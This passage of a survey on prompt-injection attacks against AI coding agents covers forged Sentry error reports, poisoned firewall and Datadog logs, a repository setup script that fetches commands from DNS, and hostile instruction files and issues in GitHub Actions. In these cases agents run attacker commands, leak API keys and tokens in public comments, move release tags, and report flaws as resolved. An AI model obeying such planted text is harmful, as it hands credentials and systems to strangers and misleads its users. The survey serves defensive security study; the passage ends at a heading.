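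Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure results from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of working code. Two other models improved by 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only about one. A line like this in an instruction file or request could therefore clearly help most models, though more than half of the results remained insecure.

Weaknesses in everyday use are often more mundane. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real users' sessions with coding agents and ran an automatic scanner over the files that the commits changed. One third of the findings were references to an outside build tool by a label that the tool's owner can later move to different code. Another 13% concerned JavaScript code that builds file paths without checking the parts. These findings are only possible weaknesses, and many may be impossible to exploit.

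An attacker who would accept any weakness in a project may therefore not need to plant one. Planting one could let the attacker choose its location and type, but the memory-file experiment found no reliable way to do that.

### Vulnerable code as an example

The code already in a repository may influence an agent more than written advice does. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this with 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). As in the memory-file study, the agent had to fill in missing code at the site of a known memory fault. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the repository contained the necessary check. Neither version had a file with instructions for the agent.

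All five agents, including those using the newest models in the test (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), wrote much less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of results that compiled and resisted the known attack was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%, across 100 runs for each version.

A change of that size would have been visible even in the small memory-file study. This suggests that an example without a check can influence an agent more than a page of arguments against checks, though the two studies used different tasks and shared no models. Part of the gap in Sun and colleagues' experiment must come from the secure version, in which the nearby code shows the agent what to write. They had no neutral version of these C and C++ tasks to separate the two effects.

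They could separate them in another experiment, in which agents wrote a new web application next to several finished ones that it didn't depend on. Compared with having no other applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was probably smaller because the agents could do this job without studying the other applications.

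The effect grew when the request included an instruction to follow the existing structure and style, which a legitimate project instruction file might easily contain. For GLM 5.3, the loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code returned Claude Opus 5 to its level without neighbouring code, but didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol. In the C and C++ tasks, the same warning narrowed the gap for every agent but didn't eliminate it for any of them.

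Sun and colleagues point out that planted examples would exploit the same mechanism, though they didn't study deliberate attacks. A contributor could submit a useful function that lacks one check, and agents might later copy the pattern. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss the function because it contains none. The attacker would still need a maintainer to accept the function, and couldn't be sure that an agent would copy it.

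When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the weakness in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, their explanation in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A separate security review by the same model, after the agent has finished, could therefore catch many weaknesses it has just written.

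## Demonstrations on developers' own machines

A proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack. Security researchers need only one success to show that the attack was possible in the product they chose, with the version and settings they used. Estimating how often it would succeed elsewhere takes repeated trials like those in LogJack and CARI. But a demonstration can include steps that those experiments skipped, such as getting a stranger's text into a log.

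Two demonstrations from June 2026 ended with an attacker's code running on a developer's machine. One began with a forged error report and the other with a repository that seemed harmless.

### A forged error report

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example uses it. When the checkout page crashes in a customer's browser, the page sends Sentry a report, which joins the shop's list of open errors. The page includes a key called a DSN (Data Source Name) that identifies which project the report belongs to. Anyone with the key can submit reports but can't use it to read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. The shop couldn't keep it secret anyway, because every visitor's browser receives it with the page.

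Anyone who visits the shop can therefore copy the key and report an error that never happened. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how this can become an attack on the shop's developers, which the company calls "agentjacking":

1. An outsider sends Sentry a forged error that includes a false "Resolution" section with a command to run.
2. Sentry stores it alongside the genuine errors.
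3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the open Sentry errors, and the agent fetches them through MCP.
4. The forged report arrives in a format that makes it look like Sentry's own advice.
5. The agent runs the command, which downloads the attacker's package and starts it with the developer's permissions.

Tenet used a test package that checked what it could reach, including access keys for cloud services, Git passwords and the addresses of private repositories. An attacker's package could have sent all of this out.

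In this attack, Sentry only stored and returned text, and the agent did the damage through its shell. The attack therefore works only if the team has connected an agent to Sentry, a developer asks about errors while the forged error is open, and the agent has permission to download and run a package.

Muncaster (2026) adds in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. This is plausible, since a general warning also had little effect in CARI.

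### What the numbers count

Many press articles repeat Tenet's figures, but Tenet is the only source for them. Most of the figures are given without a total to compare them with.

| Claim | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations exposed | Organisations with a public key that accepts forged errors | How many organisations Tenet searched; how many of the 2,388 let an agent read Sentry and run commands |
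| Over 100 agents ran the test code | Agents or organisations, depending on the account | How many received a forged error; how many had an agent read it |
| 85% success with agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex | Successful attacks, as a share of an unstated total | The number of attempts; separate results for each agent, version and permission setting |

The opening summary of Tenet's report says more than 100 agents acted on forged errors "in controlled testing", while Hackread's *Agentjacking* refers to agents at more than 100 organisations. The Hacker News links the 85% figure to a test against over 100 organisations, while The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says only that the figure comes from controlled tests.

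The success rate depends heavily on the missing denominators. If agents at exactly 100 organisations ran the test code, the rate would be about 4% if Tenet had sent forged errors to all 2,388 exposed organisations, and 85% if it had targeted only about 118. The 85% could also come from separate laboratory runs, in which case it doesn't measure the share of companies at risk.

The count of organisations is more informative than the percentage, even without a denominator. In most experiments, researchers choose the model, the tools and the permissions. If Hackread's account is right, this attack worked in set-ups that many companies had chosen for themselves, including a Fortune 100 technology company. But the accounts don't name the companies or explain how much Tenet arranged with them beforehand, so outsiders can't check this.

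Tenet also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells security for agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its public launch on 17 June, eight days after the date on the report. That interest is a reason to be careful with broader claims, such as that the attack is "invisible to every security control", but not to doubt that the path exists, since each step uses a documented feature of Sentry or an ordinary ability of a coding agent. A developer who refuses the command, a network rule that blocks the download, or an account with no access keys would stop the attack or limit the damage. Tenet's own free tool, Agent-JackStop, uses similar measures. According to SC Media, it blocks outgoing network access by default and requires a person to approve every command.

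### Sentry's reply

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from the test attack, but an attack without that string would not trigger it.

Sentry has a point, because its service has to accept reports from browsers it doesn't control and can't reliably tell a genuine report from a planted one when it arrives.

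Sentry's MCP server could still label the parts of the report that came from outside and remove the formatting that makes them resemble Sentry's own guidance. A model might follow the text anyway, but the false "Resolution" would no longer seem to come from Sentry, which would probably make the attack less successful.

### Poisoned logs at Cloudflare and Datadog

In August 2026, Tenet presented an extension called "Ghostjacking" at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Ghostjacking added attacks through Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites, and Datadog, which collects logs.

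In the Cloudflare attack, an outside attacker sends a request that the firewall is certain to block, with text imitating a security scanner's finding in the line where a browser normally identifies itself. The firewall blocks the request and records it word for word. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent "fixes" the finding by changing the company's DNS records, the directory entries that tell browsers and mail servers where to go. Visitors and email can then go to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent also reports the issue as resolved.

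The Datadog attack was closer to the original. Tenet found more than 2,700 public keys meant for websites and showed that an attacker can use such a key to plant a fake alert. When asked to check for errors, Claude Code ran the attacker's command and disclosed cloud credentials.

The new Sentry attack added a second agent, Sentry's own AI agent Seer, which read a forged error, accepted the false remedy and presented that remedy as its own analysis. Cursor then acted on the analysis. A rule to distrust text written by customers would not have helped Cursor much, because the text seemed to come from Sentry's investigation. The attack also suggests that the June filter hadn't blocked this route, unless Tenet tested the attack before Sentry added the filter.

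SC Media reports that the Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying "9 times out of 10", without a number of runs. If Tenet meant nine successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 55% to nearly 100%.

In LogJack, the same model never ran a planted command word for word. The tasks and tools differed, but the way the texts were written may matter more. Shah wrote a fixed set of texts. Tenet says it had one AI session attack another and used each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. If the Cloudflare text came from this process, the 90% applies to a text that Tenet kept because it worked. The figure would then be a poor estimate of how often an average attack succeeds, though it would still be a useful warning of what a patient attacker could do.

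Tenet found 48 organisations with a possibly vulnerable connection between Cloudflare and an agent, six of them in the Fortune 500. There may be more that it couldn't see from outside. SecurityWeek notes that nearly half of the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare and nearly half use Datadog, but using Cloudflare doesn't by itself expose a company to this attack.

### A package that fails on first use

The second June demonstration came from 0DIN (Zero Day Investigative Network), a security research team at Mozilla. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe building a repository whose files contained no openly harmful command. They downloaded it and asked Claude Code to get the project running.

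Claude Code read the setup notes, installed the required packages and tried to use the program. The program stopped with an error message that it had not been initialised, which included the command to initialise it. The agent ran that command, starting a setup script that looked up a short text the attacker had published on the internet and ran it as a command. This gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine. The developer saw only two lines of output, reporting that the platform was initialising and that the environment was ready.

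The error message would not have seemed strange to an experienced programmer, because many legitimate programs need a setup step and a good error message includes it. The agent responded just as it would to the failing discount test. Unlike the command in the forged Sentry report, which had nothing to do with any real fault, this command was the way to get the project working, so the agent had no conflict to notice between the user's request and the attacker's text.

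The attack can work without the error, although SecurityWeek writes that it relies entirely on it. Hall and Engelbrecht print the setup notes, which tell the reader to run the initialisation command before anything else. An agent that followed them in order would have run the attacker's script without seeing an error. If an agent skips that step, the error message leads it to the command when it is looking for a fix.

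### What a reader of the repository would find

The attacker kept the command in a DNS record, which can hold short pieces of text as well as addresses, so reading every file in the repository would not reveal what the command did. The attacker could also change that text at any time without touching the repository. A reviewer might look up the record, find something harmless, and approve a project that becomes dangerous the next day.

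Hall and Engelbrecht go too far, though, when they claim that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack. The setup script in the repository visibly fetches text from the internet and runs it. A careful reviewer could reject the project for that without knowing what the text says. A scanner could flag all such scripts, but it would also flag legitimate installers that download and run code.

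Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats 0DIN's main recommendation, that an agent should show what a command will execute. For this attack, the agent would have to show the fetched text as well as the script, and then run the same copy it showed, since the attacker could change the text in between.

Asking an agent to inspect the project first may not avoid the risk either. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, reported security risks in using agents to review third-party code.

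0DIN's report doesn't give the version of Claude Code, the permission mode or the number of attempts. It shows one way the attack could work but gives no success rate. Hall and Engelbrecht write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, so either the agent ran without approval or someone approved a command that looked innocent. Most of the thefts that Zhu and colleagues attempted with poisoned repositories failed. Their attack was different, but those failures are a reason not to assume that attacks like 0DIN's nearly always work.

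Like Tenet, 0DIN has something to sell, and its report advertises a security scanner. But Hall and Engelbrecht published the parts of the attack, so other researchers can test it. Nobody can test Tenet's 85% figure without knowing how many attempts Tenet made and which settings it used.

### Whether the user chose to trust it

The Next Web summed up the dispute over the Sentry attack as "Nobody wants to own the fix". Tenet blames a limitation of the models, while Sentry says it can't defend against the attack on its side. Developers of coding agents often reply to such demonstrations that the user, by choosing to trust the folder, also chose to trust whatever the agent ran there.

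That reply is quite strong for the 0DIN repository. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have run the same script, with the same result. Running a stranger's code was dangerous long before coding agents existed, and an agent can't get a project working without running some of it. An agent that refused every script that downloads something would fail on many legitimate projects. Setup notes are also normally in a README file, which OpenAI's Model Spec lets an agent follow. Hall and Engelbrecht themselves advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool recommends.

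Still, a person who sets up the project by hand can open the script and stop before running it, while a developer who hands the job to an agent may never learn that the script exists. The developer must also decide whether to trust the folder at the start, when they know least about what is in it.

Asking developers to approve each step only partly solves this. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people who get many requests may start approving risky actions without reviewing them. In the 0DIN attack, even an attentive developer would have seen little more than a request to initialise the program.

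The reply is much weaker for the Sentry attack. The developer had good reason to trust the folder, which held their own project. The harmful text came from a stranger, through a service the team had connected for an ordinary purpose. To see the danger, the developer would have had to know that Sentry accepts reports from anyone with a public key and that an agent might obey one. Under the Model Spec's rule for tool output, Codex shouldn't run a command just because an error report recommends it. A request to fix errors gives the agent some discretion, but hardly permission to install whatever an error report names.

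NVIDIA's guidance makes users responsible for inaccurate or manipulated output from AI tools, but it also lists some controls as mandatory, including limits on network access and on where an agent can write files. Setting these limits well requires knowing what the agent needs, so the agent's maker is better placed to choose safe defaults. But the maker can't know which services a particular company trusts, so exceptions are better left to the company.

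In Tenet's demonstration of the Cloudflare attack, the agent could both read the firewall's log and change the company's DNS records. Reviewing blocked requests requires only access to the log, so the simplest remedy was for the company that deployed the agent to withhold permission to change DNS records. The agent might still have treated the false finding as true and recommended the change, but a person would have had to make it.

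## Demonstrations in automated repository workflows

The Sentry and 0DIN attacks could begin only after a developer gave an agent a task. In a CI workflow, an outside attacker can start the agent, and no developer watches the run. The attacker also doesn't need a server to receive stolen data, because the agent can post it in public comments.

### From an issue to a token

Suppose the online shop publishes the code that calculates its discounts as an open-source package and uses an agent to label new issues. A stranger opens an issue about a wrong price. GitHub starts the shop's workflow on a temporary machine (a runner). The workflow copies the repository to the runner, puts the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, and starts the agent. The prompt now contains both the stranger's text and the shop's request to choose a label.

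A GitHub job that runs a coding agent holds at least two credentials: the token GitHub gives every job for acting on the repository, and an API key from the model's provider. The standard step for copying a repository, actions/checkout, saves the token on the runner's disk unless the workflow turns this off. An agent that can read files may therefore be able to read the token. If an issue contains an instruction to quote the token in the reply, and the agent obeys, the token ends up in a public comment.

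GitHub's token normally works for only one repository and expires when the job ends, but the API key works until someone revokes it. Jobs that release software may also have access to a key for a package registry, the service other developers install the package from.

A hostile issue can do harm even if the agent runs no commands. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 ready-made workflow steps that use AI, distinguishes attacks that act through the agent's tools from attacks that act through its answer when a later script uses it. For example, the shop's workflow might insert the agent's chosen label into a command. If the stranger gets the agent to answer with something other than a label, the script may run it.

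An outsider's pull request normally comes from a fork, the outsider's own copy of the repository. GitHub withholds the project's stored secrets when a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the `pull_request` event, but supplies them when the event is `pull_request_target`. A project that wants an agent to review outsiders' changes has a reason to choose `pull_request_target`, since the agent can't run without its API key. The restriction doesn't apply to workflows started by issues, which involve no fork.

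### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test such workflows on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack text. When the job ends, GitInject checks the result, such as whether the token appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. The imagined attacker can submit issues, comments and pull requests, but can't write to the main branch, read secrets or act as an administrator. No maintainer has to approve the run.

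The tests on GitHub covered five workflows with agents from four providers, nearly all with the settings from the vendors' own published examples.

| Workflow | What starts it | Token saved on the runner | What the agent may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reviewing pull requests | `pull_request` | Yes | Commands to view and comment on pull requests |
| Claude, sorting issues | An issue from any user | Yes | Anything |
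| Codex, reviewing pull requests | `pull_request` | Yes | Whatever Codex's default sandbox allows |
| Gemini, general assistant | `pull_request_target` | No | A few commands for reading and searching files |
| Cline, general assistant | A comment that mentions Cline | Yes | Anything |

The researchers changed only Gemini's starting event, which had been `pull_request`, so that the agent would receive its key on an outsider's pull request. The main results can't isolate the effect of any single setting because the model, the harness and several settings differ from one row to the next.

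The eleven attacks had four goals: stealing a credential, hiding a flaw from the agent's review, listing the owner's private repositories, and running up costs. This table groups them by goal and by where the attacker put the text. Each cell gives the number of models the attack worked on, out of the number tested.

| Position of the text and goal | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
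| Instruction file: steal a credential | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Instruction file: hide a flaw | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Pull request text: steal a credential | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Pull request text: hide a flaw | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | not tested |
| Issue text: steal a credential | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Issue text: list private repositories | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
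| Pull request text: run up costs | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The instruction file was by far the most effective place for an attack. Seven of the nine models in the main comparison followed a file such as CLAUDE.md that a stranger had included in a pull request. Isbarov and colleagues also gave these seven models the same instructions in the text of the pull request. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the instructions worked when placed in the file but failed when placed in the text. Even a model that has learned to ignore instructions in a stranger's description is likely to follow a file that the harness presents as the project's own rules.

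In the attack on the agent's judgment, the pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens unsafely. The time the comparison takes can reveal how much of a guess is right, so an attacker can work out the secret piece by piece. According to the instruction file, a separate team reviewed such code. Claude had flagged the flaw without the file, but with it described the comparison as properly handled and reported only unrelated problems. The attack needs no shell and steals nothing, so a log of the agent's commands would look normal.

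The cost attack worked everywhere but did little damage. When a pull request description had the maximum length of 65,536 characters and asked for a long answer, the repository owner paid $1.11 in model charges with Claude Opus 4.7, and even a refusal cost $0.32. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their providers, resisted both instruction-file attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 followed the instructions in both attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also followed them, even though it was the most capable Gemini model in the test. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the tests included no models from the second half of 2026.

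Isbarov and colleagues ran every combination of attack and model five times, and on GitHub all five runs always agreed. However, an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate of up to 43%. Results were also consistent in a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which another model reworded two of the attacks ten times each. All the reworded instruction files worked, and all the reworded pull request texts failed.

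The instruction-file attacks also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host code and models. A theft through the text of a pull request also worked on Hugging Face, though it had failed with the same agent on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results provide little evidence about the sites' own AI products.

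The team also tested 69 attack routes on GitHub and compared the results with the predictions of three established simulators. Fourteen routes worked on GitHub. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of them and the other two missed all fourteen, largely because a simulated runner has no saved token to steal. AgentDojo also predicted that eight other routes would succeed, but GitHub or the agent's sandbox blocked them.

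### The settings that decided the outcome

In a separate experiment, the team changed one protection at a time and repeated the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. It also checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary reviews.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary reviews still done, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save the token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
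| Give the agent fewer tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Let only trusted authors start the agent | 0 | 4 |
| Don't save the token, fewer tools, no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |

Saving the token was the worst default, because turning it off prevented three thefts and had no downside. The Gemini workflow already had this setting off, but its agent still revealed other credentials, including its own API key, when the request was in an instruction file. The same request failed when it was in the text of the pull request.

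Restricting the tools blocked the thefts but none of the four attacks on the agent's judgment. The author filter stopped every attack in the set, but only because they all came from outsiders. It also denies automatic review to outsiders, whose code arguably needs it most. Removing Markdown files protects only against the kind of instruction file the team tested. Gemini CLI, for example, also loads custom commands from files in another format.

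Isbarov and colleagues don't explain how Claude and Codex got the API keys they need. The `pull_request` event starts both review workflows, and GitHub withholds stored secrets from forks under that event. They say they changed Gemini's event for this reason, but they didn't change it for Claude or Codex. Perhaps the test pull requests came from branches inside the repository. If so, the results still show how the agents treat hostile files, but a stranger could reach those agents only in projects that supply secrets to forks.

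### A test failure that moved a release

Another attack, which the team left out of the eleven, reached the agent through a build log. A pull request added a test whose failure message listed supposed deployment steps. A workflow for repairing failed builds passed the log to Claude, with a standing instruction to carry out any deployment steps in it. In all five runs, Claude wrote the missing code and then moved an existing release tag to this unreviewed code. A tag is a label such as "version 1.0.0", and anyone whose project fetches the package by that tag would have received the new code.

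The attack worked only from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, GitHub never started the repair job because of a rule about which details it passes on for forks. Someone who can push to the repository can usually move a tag without an agent's help, so the attack gives such a contributor little new ability.

A dependency's author can also get text into a build log, without access to the repository. If a dependency printed the same steps during one of the owner's failed builds, this workflow would presumably pass them to Claude too. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test that route. Its success would also depend heavily on the standing instruction, which gave the log an authority that tool output doesn't have by default under, for example, OpenAI's Model Spec.

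### Keys posted in comments

Security researchers have found similar weaknesses in finished products. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three agents under the name "Comment and Control". All three agents sent stolen credentials out through GitHub itself.

The attack on Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems, used only the title of a pull request. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the agent posted its Anthropic API key and its GitHub token in a comment, as if they were findings of the review. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 reward. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the company's fix was to forbid one command.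 Guan said the attack would still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix.

An issue and its comments were enough to make the agent in Google's Gemini CLI Action post its API key publicly. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the system prompt, but left the agent's tools unchanged.

The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent used an issue with text hidden from human readers and exposed four credentials. A person had to assign the issue to Copilot first, so a stranger couldn't start this agent alone. Guan also got past three safeguards GitHub had built into the agent's environment. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation and paid $500. In March, it had published plans to limit which secrets a workflow receives and where the workflow can send data.

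Similarly, the attack on Claude's reviewer would work for a stranger only if the project had chosen to supply secrets to pull requests from forks. Such pull requests don't receive secrets by default, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

None of the three companies published an advisory or had the flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. This matters because many workflows keep using a fixed version of an action until a maintainer learns of a reason to change it.

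An issue can also reach an agent outside a CI workflow. The Hacker News describes RoguePilot, a flaw in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment. When a developer opened a Codespace from an issue, Copilot received the issue's text as a prompt, and instructions hidden in that text could make it leak the repository's token. The attack required a developer to open the Codespace, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

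### Private code in a public issue

GitHub's Agentic Workflows let a team describe an automated job in plain language, and an agent backed by Claude or Copilot carries it out. Levi's *GitLost* (July 2026) describes how Noma Security used such a workflow to get private data. In a public repository, Noma opened an issue that read like a request from a sales executive. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. The attack also got past guardrails that GitHub set up to prevent such leaks.

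Levi writes that an attacker needs no credentials, though opening an issue requires a GitHub account. The published run used a Noma account and repositories set up for the test, so it shows what the feature allowed but doesn't establish how many companies were vulnerable.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no change to the code can fix the flaw, and adds that GitHub hadn't documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. Both can be right, because nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a persuasive issue, but this leak also required a workflow that could read private repositories and reply publicly to strangers. An agent that handles public issues rarely needs access to private repositories, and without it, even an agent that followed every instruction in an issue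 would have had nothing private to post. A team that wants answers based on its internal code could send them to a private channel.

### The vendors' own repositories

It is harder to blame misconfiguration for the flaws that Elad Meged of Novee Security presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (eSecurity Planet) reports that Novee found them in the vendors' own repositories, which ran the default configurations. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) adds that Meged took secrets from those repositories.

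In each case, an outsider only had to write an issue. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes what the agents could then reach:

- Claude Code could run the attacker's code on the runner, which might expose API tokens and allow changes to the repository. A subsequent flaw allowed data theft by another route.
- Gemini CLI could reach sensitive credentials. This flaw received 10.0 for severity, the highest possible score.
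- In Codex's workflow for spotting duplicate issues, one agent could leave behind a file of instructions that a second agent then followed.

The Codex case shows why splitting a job between two agents doesn't by itself protect the second one. The second agent may never see the stranger's issue, but it trusts what the first agent left on the same machine.

All three vendors issued fixes. Novee also found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. That is few compared with the roughly 34,000 workflow files that refer to the three vendors' actions, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many repositories Novee checked. The press accounts also omit the number of attempts for every attack.

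### From one repository to its users

A token leaked from the shop's discount package would first affect the shop. If the attacker could use it to change the package, every project that installed the next version would run the attacker's code. The demonstrations support some of these steps much better than others.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes an agent in a workflow obey | Demonstrated in GitInject, Comment and Control, GitLost and Novee's work |
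| The agent reveals a credential | Demonstrated in GitInject, Comment and Control and Novee's work |
| The attacker uses the credential to change the repository | Mostly inferred for credentials leaked by agents; seen in attacks with tokens stolen in other ways |
| The project's release process publishes the change | Also seen in those attacks; in GitInject, an agent moved a release tag, but only from the owner's account |
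| Other people install the altered package | Inferred in all of these demonstrations |

The attack is most likely to fail when the attacker tries to use the stolen credential. GitHub's job token expires when the job ends, so an attacker has to use it within minutes, and a workflow that only needs to comment can use a token without permission to change code. A stolen model key lets the attacker spend the owner's money but doesn't give access to the repository. To alter a package, an attacker usually needs either a token with broader permissions or a way to get from the agent's job into the release job.

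Criminals have shown how much they can do with a more powerful token. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 10 November 2026, in which an attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. More than 10,000 of these pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account could access but did not own. In over 1,800 repositories, the attacker's code ran and sent out secrets.

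Automatic publishing then carried the code into two packages without any further action by their maintainers. One was a PHP package, and the security company Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened it as compromised. The other was a Go module, where the code sat in a file that Go never runs when it builds a program, so it didn't necessarily reach the module's users. This account doesn't connect the original thefts to coding agents.

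*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a route from a GitHub issue to a back door in the next release of OpenAI's Codex. Worty and Madder started with text in an issue for the agent that labels issues in the Codex project, then got past the agent's sandbox and towards the package through which developers install Codex. This isn't evidence that any user received a back door. The Cline project had already suffered a real attack of this kind in February 2026, which the company Software Mansion traces from an issue to a malicious package.

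Houwing (2026) notes in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub has made many changes to its workflow system over the past year in response to attacks on packages. Since 28 July, for example, GitHub has held potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Some of the older demonstrations may therefore no longer work as described.

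That hold blocks attackers who use a stolen token to add their own workflow. It may do less against a hostile issue, because the issue starts the project's own workflow, which looks the same as usual. The hold also doesn't cover private repositories. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that planted workflows ran there without approval and printed the repositories' secrets into their logs, which the attacker then downloaded.

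## What has been observed in live use

Researchers staged nearly all of the attacks described so far, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone tries one for real. Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware looked for real attempts on GitHub. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, they searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and the README files of the two million most-starred repositories, for text that people can't see but agents can.

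### Searching for text that people can't see

Anyone who writes an issue on GitHub can include an HTML comment. GitHub hides the comment on the displayed page but keeps it in the raw text, which most agents receive. In July 2026, for example, an issue filed with Google's Gemini CLI project would have looked to a maintainer like an ordinary report that the program crashed on API keys with special characters. A hidden comment in the issue told the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues to copy the job's GitHub token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

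About 95 million of the items were new issues and pull requests, including every public one from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

Nakibly and Babo first tried searching one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 123 candidates left after some filtering, 116 were false alarms, often from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. So they searched for hidden text instead, whatever its wording, and narrowed the results in steps:

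| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, leaving out known bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not just text from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as addressed to AI | 2,281 |

Many projects put hidden guidance in their issue templates, and GitHub copies it into every new issue. Without the template check, the census would have attributed that text to contributors.

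The models were poor at recognising attacks. The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but the manual review confirmed only 32 of these and found 11 more that the model had labelled differently. The model's count was about 24 times the reviewed total of 43, which is a good reason to distrust unchecked automated counts of prompt injection.

The reviewers counted an instruction as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. They didn't count hostile instructions that project owners planted to test their project's own agent, or probes that were clearly harmless tests.

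| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate or instruct a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steer what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| Restrict agents, make them identify themselves or trap them | 345 | 15% |
| Attack someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

The READMEs of 107 repositories had hidden text for agents, and four of these contained attacks. There were only two different attacks, because each also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. One was an instruction for language models to buy a certain digital token, added by the project's own lead developer. The other was an instruction for coding agents to run a long download and training job without asking the user to confirm. A further search of 250,000 READMEs in newly created repositories found no attacks.

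Hidden instructions are about as common on the open web as in the data Nakibly and Babo studied. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found 15,387 of them, mostly in a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses. Nakibly and Babo put that at 13 per million web pages, compared with 16 per million items in their own data. The web figure should be about 10, because 3,312 of the instructions came from two other sources that Khodayari's team searched specifically for injections. The purposes differ between the two datasets. On the web, the most common instruction told the model to return random numbers, and many others were meant to protect a site's content or expose bots.

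### The attacks on GitHub

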